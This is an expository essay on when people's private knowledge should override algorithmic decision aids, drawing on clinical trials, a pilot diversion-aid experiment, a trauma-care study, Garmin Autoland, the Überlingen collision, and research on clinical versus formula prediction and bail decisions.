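A competent doctor's inclination can reflect information missing from the data. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2022), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, propose asking the doctor a question such as "if you were to choose, would you transfer the patient to an ICU?" before the system makes its recommendation. The system then uses the answer as an input, along with age, test results and other data.

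In a hypothetical group of patients who look identical in the system's data, the doctor would transfer half to intensive care because of something she sees at the bedside.

| Survival | Doctor would transfer | Doctor would not | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| In intensive care | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| On the ward | 60% | 90% | 75% |

The hospital's records contain only the 80 per cent survival rate in intensive care and the 90 per cent rate on the ward, because each patient went where the doctor chose. An advisor that learned from these records would conclude that intensive care is harmful. A randomized trial would correct this error by showing 82.5 per cent survival in intensive care and 75 per cent on the ward, so an advisor that learned from the trial would recommend intensive care for everyone. Even if the trial were faultless, following that recommendation would give 82.5 per cent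 survival, while the doctor achieves 85 per cent on her own, the average of 80 and 90.

Combining the trial with the records gives the best rule. The subtraction from the casino example recovers the missing 60 and 85 per cent, and the completed table shows that the system should follow the doctor's choice. With two options, a shortcut is to let the person's choice stand if results under people's own choices are at least as good as the trial's results for the other option. In the hospital, 85 per cent is higher than both trial figures, so the doctor's choice should stand whichever treatment she favours. In the casino, 15 per cent is lower than the trial's 30 per cent, so the gambler should switch.

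Stensrud and colleagues prove, by the same reasoning as Good's, that the best rule using the doctor's answer is never worse on average than the best rule without it. It is also never worse than the doctor's existing practice, because always doing what the doctor says is one of the rules it is chosen from. For patients with the same recorded data, the rule gives one of three instructions. If intensive care helps both the patients she would transfer and those she wouldn't, or harms both, her answer makes no difference and she should follow the ordinary algorithm. If it helps only the patients she would transfer, she should follow her own judgment, and if it helps only the others, she should do the opposite.

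The doctor does not have to reveal her intention. The system could show what it recommends if she was going to transfer the patient and what it recommends if she wasn't, and she could read the recommendation that applies to her.

Stensrud and colleagues also applied the idea to a trial in northern Sumatra that randomly selected which of 450 villages would be offered vitamin A for young children. Not every child who was offered the supplement took it, so the average effect on one-year survival can only be narrowed to a range, from a loss of 19.46 percentage points to a gain of 0.54. For children who would take the supplement if offered, the estimate is a single number, a gain of 0.32 points, but for those who wouldn't, the range is even wider than for all children together. Knowing a child's inclination to take the supplement therefore supports a recommendation for the first group but doesn't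 resolve the uncertainty for the second.

### When the inclination stops helping

The doctor's answer adds nothing if she decides only on facts that the system already has. Zhang and Bareinboim prove this, as do Stensrud and colleagues. So if her answer does improve results, some unrecorded factor must have influenced both decisions and outcomes. It may then be possible to find out what she is noticing and record it directly, which would improve decisions further. In a common argument with designers, a doctor says that she has been acting on useful information the system lacks. She is denying the assumption that lets designers learn from past records alone, which is that nothing unrecorded affected both treatment and outcome.

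A yes or no also shows only that the doctor noticed something, not what she noticed. The system can only give her answer the weight it deserved on average in past cases, and broken-leg cases are by definition too rare to have affected that average much. If a doctor's intuition about ordinary patients is usually poor, the system may learn to disregard or even reverse her choices, including when she knows something decisive. The method suits unrecorded facts that influence many decisions, such as how ill patients look, but someone still has to enter a rare fact into the system.

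People may also change their behaviour once they know that a system is using their intentions. Suppose the gamblers learn that the casino's odds are against them and begin to prefer the better machine. An advisor that still reverses their choices would send them back to a 15 per cent chance of winning. Stensrud and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if doctors no longer form intentions as they did in the original data. They suggest asking doctors what they would have intended before seeing the study's results, which relies heavily on the doctors' memory and honesty.

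Long treatments make it harder to get honest answers about what a person would choose. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, observe that a person whose choice has no effect has little reason to state it or even think about it, and that her answers may become unreliable after the algorithm has contradicted her several times. They propose letting the human decide until switching to the algorithm is expected to improve the outcome, and letting the algorithm decide from then on. The human's choices before the switch are then real decisions, and the algorithm can use them as evidence. In theory, the best rule of this kind does at least as well as either party alone, but learning that rule requires data that trials seldom collect. The paper's main example, a trial of treatments for chronic back pain with 630 patients, did not record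 what their physicians would have recommended.

The subtraction also works only when there are two options and the records and the trial describe the same population. With three or more options, researchers generally have to ask people which option they intend to choose and then randomize them, which raises the ethical problem again. A rule estimated from few patients may perform worse than the doctor it is meant to improve on. The guarantee covers only the rule's final recommendation, so it no longer applies if the doctor overrides that recommendation.

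Asking also takes the operator's time. Zhang and Bareinboim tested agents that could consult the physician for only part of the simulation. With a limit of 10 per cent of the time, the score rose from about 12,160 to 13,023. It rose to 15,580 with a limit of 50 per cent and to 18,736 with 90 per cent. The benefit grew roughly in proportion to the share of decisions on which the agents consulted the physician, so in that simulated clinic a few well-timed questions could not replace frequent consultation.

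## What happens in emergencies when the system cannot see a decisive fact?

In an emergency, the operator may have only minutes or seconds to notice that the advisor lacks a fact. Zhang and colleagues studied this by testing their diversion aid on 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, the median pilot had 2,500 flight hours, and half had carried out at most one diversion. Each pilot sat at a simulated Airbus A320 with the aid on a tablet beside them. They worked alone, although airliners fly with two pilots. They thought aloud while choosing an airport, which they had to name but not fly to.

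The aid came in four versions, and eight pilots used each. All four had a map and a table of nearby airports, with columns for runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel.

| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Map and table only |
| Recommendations | Not available | Up to three recommended airports at the top, with colored warnings |
| Continuous hints | Table with colored warnings about possible problems | Warnings adjusted to the emergency, no recommendations |
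| Both | Same as continuous hints | Same as recommendations |

The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It gave each airport a weighted score and penalized a missed criterion more than it rewarded an exceeded one. Pilots could give the aid information only by choosing the type of emergency from a menu, which changed the criteria, or, in the versions with recommendations, by editing the criteria themselves. Other facts could affect the decision only if the pilot thought of them.

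### A heart attack over the sea

The first of the three scenarios, an engine failure after takeoff from Geneva, was meant to build trust in the aid. The aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there.

In the second scenario, the aircraft was over the sea on its way from Tenerife to Munich when a passenger became pale and sweaty, vomited and complained of extreme chest pain. A doctor in the next seat suspected a heart attack. The aid recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. Before the experiment, the researchers had discussed the scenario with a focus group of four other pilots, who said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, whichever was faster. These pilots wanted to stay in Europe because continuing the flight would be easier from there and they assumed the passenger would get better treatment. The researchers therefore expected many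 pilots to be uncomfortable with the recommendation.

But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, for the same reasons as the focus group, but thought it mattered more that Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Some pilots who had flown in the region said that colleagues were often biased against diverting to Africa, and that the bias was unwarranted here. The aid doesn't seem to have caused the agreement, since seven of the eight pilots with the baseline version also chose Casablanca, while the eighth chose Faro.

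The pilots weighed considerations that the aid lacked, and nearly all still made the choice it recommended. In the terms of the two-hospital example, those considerations had no value for this decision because they didn't change the destination. The pilots' agreement with the aid doesn't prove that Casablanca was the better choice for the passenger. That depends on how much a ten-minute delay harms such a patient and how much the care in the two cities differs, and the pilots had to guess both.

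### A closed airport and a full one

The third flight was going from Sharm El Sheikh in Egypt to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, the pilot learned that a power outage had closed Hamburg for at least the next few hours. The aid's first recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But the aid didn't take traffic into account, and the closure affected every aircraft bound for Hamburg, many of which would also head for Hanover. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover ran out of room.

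The researchers counted a pilot as overreliant if she chose Hanover without considering traffic. If a pilot asked air traffic control about traffic, or expected it to be manageable, the researchers told her that Hanover was already filling up.

| | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
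| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Avoided Hanover for other reasons only | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make the error as pilots without AI. If the recommendations had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large in that direction would be 0.02, according to an exact test. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.18, which just includes 1, or no difference. The two results differ because the interval relies on an approximation that works poorly for groups of eight. The ratio was 4 for continuous hints (interval 0.56 to 28.40, probability 0.14) and 3 for both together (0.39 to 23.07, probability 0.28).

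The researchers compared three versions with the baseline, and a standard correction for three comparisons raises the 0.02 to about 0.06, which is another reason for caution. The experiment also provides little evidence that adding continuous hints protects pilots from a misleading recommendation. The same test gives a probability of about 0.16 when applied to the counts for the recommendations version and the version with both recommendations and hints.

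The second and third rows of the table complicate the result further. Two of the seven baseline pilots who avoided Hanover did not mention traffic and chose Berlin because it was closer. Five pilots in the baseline group and two in the recommendations group thought of traffic, a smaller difference than in errors, which one baseline pilot and six pilots with recommendations made. The recommendation therefore seems to have done harm partly by directing pilots to Hanover, which they might otherwise have avoided by luck.

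Lack of warning can't explain the errors, because the researchers had told all the pilots that the AI considered nothing outside the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it and contact anyone they would contact on a real flight. The focus group had raised the traffic at Hanover without prompting, so the problem was within an ordinary pilot's knowledge. But the overreliant pilots needed to think of it while looking at a list with Hanover at the top. The Hanover result suggests that having private information, as earlier sections assumed people do, is not enough if the display doesn't bring it to mind.

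Three pilots in the recommendations group set the recommendations aside and generated their own options. Only two pilots in the group thought of traffic, and both were among these three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that independent reasoning helps pilots think beyond the limits of the system. This is plausible, but with only three pilots it is equally possible that the more careful ones both ignored the list and remembered the traffic.

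The display's warnings, like its recommendations, influenced pilots. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, with braking conditions of "medium to good". The versions with warnings reported this accurately, but marking it in red exaggerated its importance. Pilots with the baseline version either dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them. Many pilots with warnings also considered the wet runways harmless but found the red hard to ignore. One admitted that the color made him look at Hanover, although he knew that "medium to good" was fine.

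Asking another party could also reinforce the error. If a pilot asked which airport the airline preferred, the researchers answered Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. A pilot already leaning towards Hanover could take this as confirmation, but the airline's preference had nothing to do with how full the airport was, which only a question about traffic would have revealed.

Some pilots were surprised when the aid didn't recommend their favorite airport, so they removed or relaxed criteria until it did. They then took the recommendation as confirmation. Removing a criterion is reasonable if it doesn't matter for the flight, but the resulting recommendation is no longer independent evidence. One pilot reconsidered his choice after he couldn't get the aid to recommend it.

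In the interviews, 17 pilots found recommendations helpful or suggested adding them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Seventeen pilots also asked what the figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Far fewer asked how the aid weighted its criteria. Pilots need to know what the figures cover to judge which facts are missing, though the Hanover errors show that a general statement about coverage isn't enough.

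Every pilot saw the scenarios in the same order, so the misleading recommendation came after two that nearly all of them had accepted. In real use, an aid would also usually perform well before a rare failure, but because of this order the result may not apply to pilots who are new to the aid.

### Advice that comes after the decision

In the trauma study *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, clinicians had often made up their minds before the advice appeared. The 35 participants were surgeons, emergency and critical care physicians and one nurse practitioner, from six American health systems. Each heard 12 reports based on the real cases of injured children treated at one hospital and decided, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants then had 30 seconds to answer. Half of the cases were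 borderline for transfusion and half for neurosurgery.

Participants had no AI support for three cases. For three others, a display summarized the findings and marked the abnormal ones as a voice read them out. For the remaining six, the same display also showed risk estimates and recommendations after the report ended. The researchers scripted the advice so that nine of every twelve recommendations were right. They warned participants that the system could make mistakes, but didn't say how often.

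The analysis covered 816 decisions by 34 participants, excluding one who had technical trouble. Compared with no AI support, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendations (95 per cent interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), which is compatible with no effect. The difference between the two kinds of support was also too small to rule out chance. The next table shows the share of correct answers by when participants settled on them.

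| | Settled during the report | Settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Answers settled during the report were more accurate in the condition with recommendations, even though the recommendations appeared only after the report. This may be partly because anyone who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the advice was counted in the second column instead of the first. But few answers changed at that stage, so chance or differences between the cases probably contributed too, and the recommendations may have helped less than the overall figure suggests.

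The standard for a correct answer is also open to question. For transfusion, two physicians had reviewed each child's record and agreed on the answer. For neurosurgery, the correct answer was whatever the hospital had done, so a participant who disagreed with a mistaken surgeon would have been marked wrong.

The next table gives the number of decisions in the six cases with recommendations.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
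|---|---|---|
| Participant moved on before the advice appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Advice appeared, final answer right | 132 | 36 |
| Advice appeared, final answer wrong | 69 | 34 |
| Time ran out | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

Participants mostly kept the answers they already had. They had 66 wrong answers on the screen when correct advice appeared, and they corrected only 15 of them. They had 31 right answers on the screen when wrong advice appeared, and they abandoned only two. In this experiment, participants failed to use good advice more often than they gave up a right answer for bad advice.

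However, the display summarized the same findings that participants heard, so they had no private information. The researchers had also planted the errors in borderline cases. The results therefore don't show what clinicians would do if the advice were wrong because it didn't account for something they had noticed at the bedside.

The comments address that question only indirectly. Eighteen participants said they considered the recommendations and twelve said they ignored them, some because of the lack of nuance described earlier. One surgeon said that many of these decisions depend more on values than on data. An emergency physician found disagreement useful even when the AI was wrong, because it made her stop and think. Others worried about the legal consequences of departing from the advice, and a surgical resident said that a junior doctor might be afraid to contradict it. So a doctor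 who notices that the system is missing a fact may still follow its advice, because they would have to defend overriding it.

### A conscious crew and a report of incapacitation

During a real emergency in December 2025, Garmin's Emergency Autoland lacked a fact that was obvious to everyone on board. If the pilots cannot fly, the system takes control of a small aircraft, selects an airport and lands there. It acts instead of advising, but a capable pilot can cancel it, so a crew still has to decide whether to override it.

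In AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says that a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically and flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Flightradar24's *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time* reproduces a message that Autoland broadcast on the way, which included the words "pilot incapacitation".

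The message was wrong. The company also said in its statement, according to AIN, that the reports of incapacitation came solely from the system's automated messages. The company has an interest in how its crew appears, but independent evidence supports its account. The Air Current reported that a pilot flying nearby recorded one of the King Air's pilots talking on the radio.

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the American aviation regulator, explains how such a mistake can happen. After an emergency descent, the system activates if it detects no pilot input. The notice covers three other aircraft types, so details may differ on the King Air. The system can't measure consciousness directly, so it infers it from the use of the controls. It was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before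 it crashed, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. After a loss of pressure at altitude, a lack of input is a strong sign that something is wrong, but pilots who are conscious and wearing masks may also leave the controls alone for a while.

Buffalo River Aviation said the pilots knew that Autoland had engaged and chose not to cancel it. They were in cloud over mountains with ice forming on the aircraft, and they didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the system. The pilots monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The aircraft landed safely, and neither pilot needed medical treatment.

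The crew let Autoland fly the aircraft, but controllers should still have heard what the crew knew, and the radios made this difficult. In the recording described by The Air Current, a pilot says they can talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice adds that the system won't let them switch unless they cancel Autoland. To correct the message on an ordinary frequency, they would have had to give up the automation they had decided to keep. Garmin had expected passengers to use the system and had spent less time considering what a conscious pilot would need.

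A false report of incapacitation can affect controllers and other aircraft. According to the FAA notice, the system waits 25 seconds after the first distress call so that controllers can clear other aircraft. Controllers then have to plan for an aircraft that will not follow their instructions and may land against the direction of other traffic. The FAA's first public statement, quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating.

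Autoland also lacks other facts that a conscious crew might supply. According to the FAA notice, it doesn't check for notices of closed or shortened runways, receive reports of poor braking, or detect people and equipment on the runway. It cannot see and avoid other aircraft. The Air Current found that the King Air's manual describes the system only in general terms and doesn't mention that it cannot abandon a landing and try again. A crew that plans to step in when the system lacks important information needs to know about this limit. The omission hardly matters if the pilots are unconscious, as Garmin and the regulator assumed in their safety case.

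It is too early to say how often the system mistakes a conscious crew for an incapacitated one. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in October 2026 that this was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency.

### When the machine has the missing fact

In the Überlingen collision, the automated system had the decisive information that the human controller lacked. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154M collided near Lake Constance in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to the German accident investigation bureau's official report, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004).

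Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft by radio. It first warns the crew about possible traffic. If a collision threatens, it then issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one crew receives an instruction to descend, the other receives one to climb.

The aviation journalist David Learmount set out the sequence from the flight recorders and the air traffic control tapes. The controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly, and its crew complied within seven seconds. While they were descending, TCAS instructed them to climb. They decided to keep descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated his order, which may have confirmed their decision. Twenty-eight seconds after the first advisory, TCAS instructed them to climb faster, and they ignored that too.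 Meanwhile, the crew of the 757 had followed their own advisory to descend, so the two aircraft were descending towards each other.

The controller did not know that TCAS had told the 757 to descend, so telling the Tupolev to descend was a reasonable way to separate the aircraft given what he knew. The TCAS instruction to climb was better because it took the 757's advisory into account. But the Tupolev's crew had also received the opposite instruction from a person whose job was to see the whole airspace, and they had no easy way to tell that the TCAS advisory was based on information he lacked.

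The controller's working conditions also limited what he could notice. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that he was working alone at a job that needed at least two people, and that investigators criticized his employer, Skyguide, rather than his competence. One of their main technical recommendations was to send TCAS advisories to controllers automatically, which EUROCONTROL's *Review Of ACAS RA Downlink* (2003) had already assessed for feasibility and usefulness. Sending the advisories would reduce the asymmetry by giving the controller the machine's information. The other solution is a fixed rule about whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflict.

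The investigators also wanted this rule. FlightGlobal quotes their view that the only procedure TCAS allows after a resolution advisory is to follow it, even against a controller's instructions. This is compatible with the earlier argument that a person should use every fact she has, because an override works differently when two parties have to coordinate. A pilot who overrides TCAS undermines the other crew's instruction, which assumes that both crews will comply, whereas the captain in the two-hospital example could override the router without affecting anyone else's plan.

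Departing from an automated advisory is a risk even for a pilot with private information. An FAA bulletin (2022) describes an incident in which an Airbus A321 received an advisory to climb and a Boeing 737 received one to descend. The A321's pilot started to climb, then followed the controller's instruction to descend, and later said that he had preferred to avoid the other aircraft visually. Seeing the 737 gave him useful information that the controller lacked. But the 737 was also descending, as its own advisory required, and the aircraft passed less than two nautical miles apart with 100 feet of vertical separation.

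### What time pressure changes

Time pressure reduces the number of options people consider. In the experiment with pilots, the engine failure was moderately urgent, and pilots tended to compare the first few airports in the table. With the heart attack they tended to check only the first, and with the closed airport, where there was no hurry, nearly all generated options of their own. Pilots with recommendations saw the recommended airport first. For the others, the table was sorted by flying time by default, so the nearest airport came first. Even without recommendations, then, the default order favors one option when pilots have no time to read further. The nearest airport was a sensible first option for the heart attack, but it would not have been for an emergency in which distance mattered less.

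Pressure also leaves less time to exchange facts. In about a third of the trauma decisions that were due to receive a recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. In about half of all the decisions, they gave a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs but before any examination findings. They changed only 11 per cent of their first answers. Clinicians who don't wait for more findings are unlikely to stop and enter one into a system.

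A collision threat leaves even less time. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the first traffic warning in the 757 came at 21:34:42 and the advisory to descend at 21:34:56. Fourteen seconds is too short for a useful discussion of what the controller knows.

Time pressure can keep people closer to whatever came first, whether that was the machine's advice or their own idea. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes two experiments with non-experts that varied the time available. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and more time made them more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed recommendations only after people had made an initial decision, and more time made them more willing to change their answer and accept the advice. The trauma participants, who mostly kept their early answers,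 fit this pattern.

More time does not necessarily prevent such errors either. The Hanover errors happened in the one pilot scenario without time pressure. Average decision time in that scenario did not differ clearly between the four versions, so pilots with recommendations apparently took about as long as the others, but fewer of them used that time to think about traffic.

Preparing before an emergency can help. Pilots with continuous hints could study the surrounding airports during normal flight, and many of those who later also received recommendations had already settled on Casablanca for anything urgent. When the heart attack came, the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone, although the 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. Preparation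 was less useful in the other scenarios. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine while the aircraft's position changed, and when the destination closed, pilots had prepared for a quick landing instead. People who ask a chatbot about an emergency rarely have a plan prepared in advance.

Designers also have to decide when advice should appear. In a trauma room, the system receives most of its information at the same time as the team, or later. Early advice can stop the team from preparing a transfusion that the patient doesn't need, but it relies on fewer findings and is more likely to be wrong. Advice given after the full examination is better informed, but the team may already have acted by then.

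## Does what people know beyond the system's data improve decisions?

Good proved that an extra fact cannot make decisions worse on average, as long as the person who has it uses it correctly. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The experts have seldom done better, even though researchers often gave them more information than the formulas used.

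### More information, no better predictions

In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. Sarbin compared their predictions with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these and other information, including notes from a preliminary interviewer, tests of personality and vocational interests, and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They also interviewed each student. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the counsellors predicted women's grades about as accurately as the equation did, and men's grades less accurately.

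Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and a formula's, and the formula did at least as well in all of them. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies of health and human behaviour, ranging from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violations. They counted a difference only if it might matter in practice, such as 60 per cent of predictions right against 50. By that standard, the formula was better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinician was better in 8. The formula never had more information than the clinician, and in most of the studies the clinician had everything the formula had and more.

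The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to a combination of chance and the clinicians' extra information, which they think probably also contributed to many of the 64 ties. If so, the extra information helped, but the clinicians lost at least as much in how they combined everything they knew. Experience and professional training made little difference.

In an older study from the same review, Wittman (1941) built a scale to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. Raters scored its 30 items, some of them highly interpretive, from each patient's social history and psychiatric examination. Among patients who went into remission, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 per cent and the hospital's psychiatrists for 52 per cent. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. The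 scale depended on people to notice facts and form clinical impressions, but it predicted better than the psychiatrists because it combined those impressions the same way every time.

The record is strong, but it covers a somewhat different situation from the captain's. Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which each side had information that the other lacked, as a pilot and a diversion aid usually do. They also excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict while the formula had to predict every case, because the clinicians might have skipped the hard ones. That was fair for their purpose, but an operator who accepts most recommendations and overrides a few is also choosing her cases, and she needs to be right only in the ones she overrides. The studies also measured accuracy over all cases, so a fact that mattered to one patient in a thousand would hardly have affected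 the result.

### Too many broken legs

One compromise is to follow the formula except in broken-leg cases. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in the journal *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

This can happen even to someone whose private information is real. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. Ten of them are broken-leg cases, and the formula is wrong about all ten. It is right about 80 per cent of the other 990, or 792. An expert notices all ten broken-leg cases but also mistakes 50 ordinary cases for broken-leg cases, and she reverses the formula's prediction in all 60.

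| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real broken legs | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Imagined broken legs | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The number of correct predictions falls from 792 to 772. This expert catches every real exception and is mistaken about only 5 per cent of ordinary cases, yet she would do better to leave the formula alone. If she imagines *n* broken legs, she corrects 10 + 0.2*n* errors and introduces 0.8*n*, so she breaks even at about 17, or fewer than 2 per cent of the ordinary cases. If there were only one real broken leg in the 1,000, imagining just two would make her less accurate than the formula.

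The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. In the two-hospital example, one justified diversion to the cardiac hospital gains as much as five needless ones lose, so a captain can be wrong about most of her suspicions and still do more good than harm by acting on them. The two kinds of error may be closer in harm when a clinician predicts grades or parole violations, which would leave much less room for mistaken suspicions.

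### What a judge sees at a bail hearing

A judge who decides on bail sees the defendant in person and can notice things that are not in the file. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether seeing such things improves judges' decisions. They used an algorithm that predicted what defendants would do if released, based on the recorded facts.

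Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done on release, a problem called selective labels. The researchers got around it by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges release many more people than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Because of the near-random assignment, their defendants are alike on average. The algorithm picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, leaving 70 whose behaviour is known because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of these 70 offend or miss their court dates than of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm has chosen better at the same release rate. The rate has to be the same because a judge could otherwise look more skilful just by jailing more people.

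The algorithm did better in the comparison. To find out why, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This model captures only the part of a judge's decisions that the recorded facts explain, so it leaves out anything else the judge noticed in the courtroom. If those observations are useful, leaving them out should make the decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded instead that a key problem was that judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal.

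Judges may care about outcomes that the algorithm does not predict, such as violent crime, and a decision that looks like noise in predicting missed court dates may serve one of those other aims. The conclusion also concerns judges' unexplained decisions taken together. A judge who is swayed by a defendant's manner on most days but learns something decisive once a month will still look noisy overall.

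### The swap test

A person can therefore predict worse than a formula and still know something that the formula lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give a small mathematical example. An outcome *Y* depends on a recorded fact *X*, an unrecorded fact *U* and chance:

$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1$$

An algorithm that sees only *X* predicts *X*, which is the best it can do. The expert sees both facts but uses them crudely. She registers only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some random error of her own:

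$$\hat{Y} = \operatorname{sign}(X) + \operatorname{sign}(U) + \varepsilon_2$$

Her predictions can be much worse than the algorithm's if her errors are large, but they contain information about *U* that no algorithm trained on *X* could supply. Her random errors can have causes unrelated to the case. For example, the paper cites a study by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team.

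Comparing accuracy cannot distinguish this expert from one who has only *X* and decides erratically. Alur and colleagues therefore devised another test, which starts by pairing cases whose recorded data are identical or nearly so. Suppose two patients have the same recorded facts. The doctor admitted one, who turned out to need treatment, and sent home the other, who didn't. Swapping the two decisions on paper would turn two correct decisions into two errors. If the doctor had used only the recorded facts and whim, pairs in which both decisions were wrong would be just as common, and swapping would improve accuracy as often as it reduced it.

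The researchers then toss a coin for every pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors in the resulting artificial dataset. They repeat this, typically a thousand times. If almost none of the artificial datasets has as few errors as the real one, the doctor was probably using something outside the recorded data. The test does not require a model of how the doctor thinks or a particular algorithm to compare her with.

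Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. To judge which of these patients need to stay in hospital, doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for measures such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The patient's health record may not mention this either, but a doctor can ask.

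The researchers counted each decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and need readmission within 30 days. About 42 per cent of patients had one of these outcomes. The next table compares the physicians with rules for admitting everyone above a certain score.

| Decision rule | Admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome whom it admits | Other patients whom it sends home |
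|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

On this evidence the simple rules look better, at least with a threshold of 1 or 2. They miss a few more of the patients who have bad outcomes and spare many others a hospital stay. (The last rule has the most correct decisions but sends home more than a quarter of the patients who should have stayed, which few hospitals would accept.)

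But the physicians passed the swap test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. If the physicians had used no outside information, a swap would have been equally likely to add or remove errors in each of those 44 pairs. The real decisions were more accurate than those in any of the 1,000 artificial datasets. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The physicians did know something beyond the recorded inputs, but the effect was visible in fewer than one pair in twenty.

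The decision to admit can affect the outcome, which is a serious problem for the result and one the researchers partly acknowledge. A patient in a hospital bed may get urgent treatment for a bleed that would have stopped by itself at home. The admission would then count as correct, although the doctor had no special knowledge. The researchers argue that this matters less here because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment and because they could see whether patients who went home came back, but these points only reduce the problem.

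The test also shows only that doctors use information beyond the score's nine inputs. A system that could read the whole medical record might capture some of that information. Some of what looks like bedside knowledge could also come from the blood tests, because the score groups their results into broad bands. However, the researchers found similar results when they defined the inputs in other ways.

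### Finding the patients for whom it matters

If a doctor's knowledge makes a difference for only some patients, it helps to know which ones in advance. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) extend the idea of identical pairs to groups of patients whom no model of a chosen type can tell apart. Within each group, their method uses past cases to estimate how well the doctor's opinion predicts the outcome, and weights the opinion accordingly.

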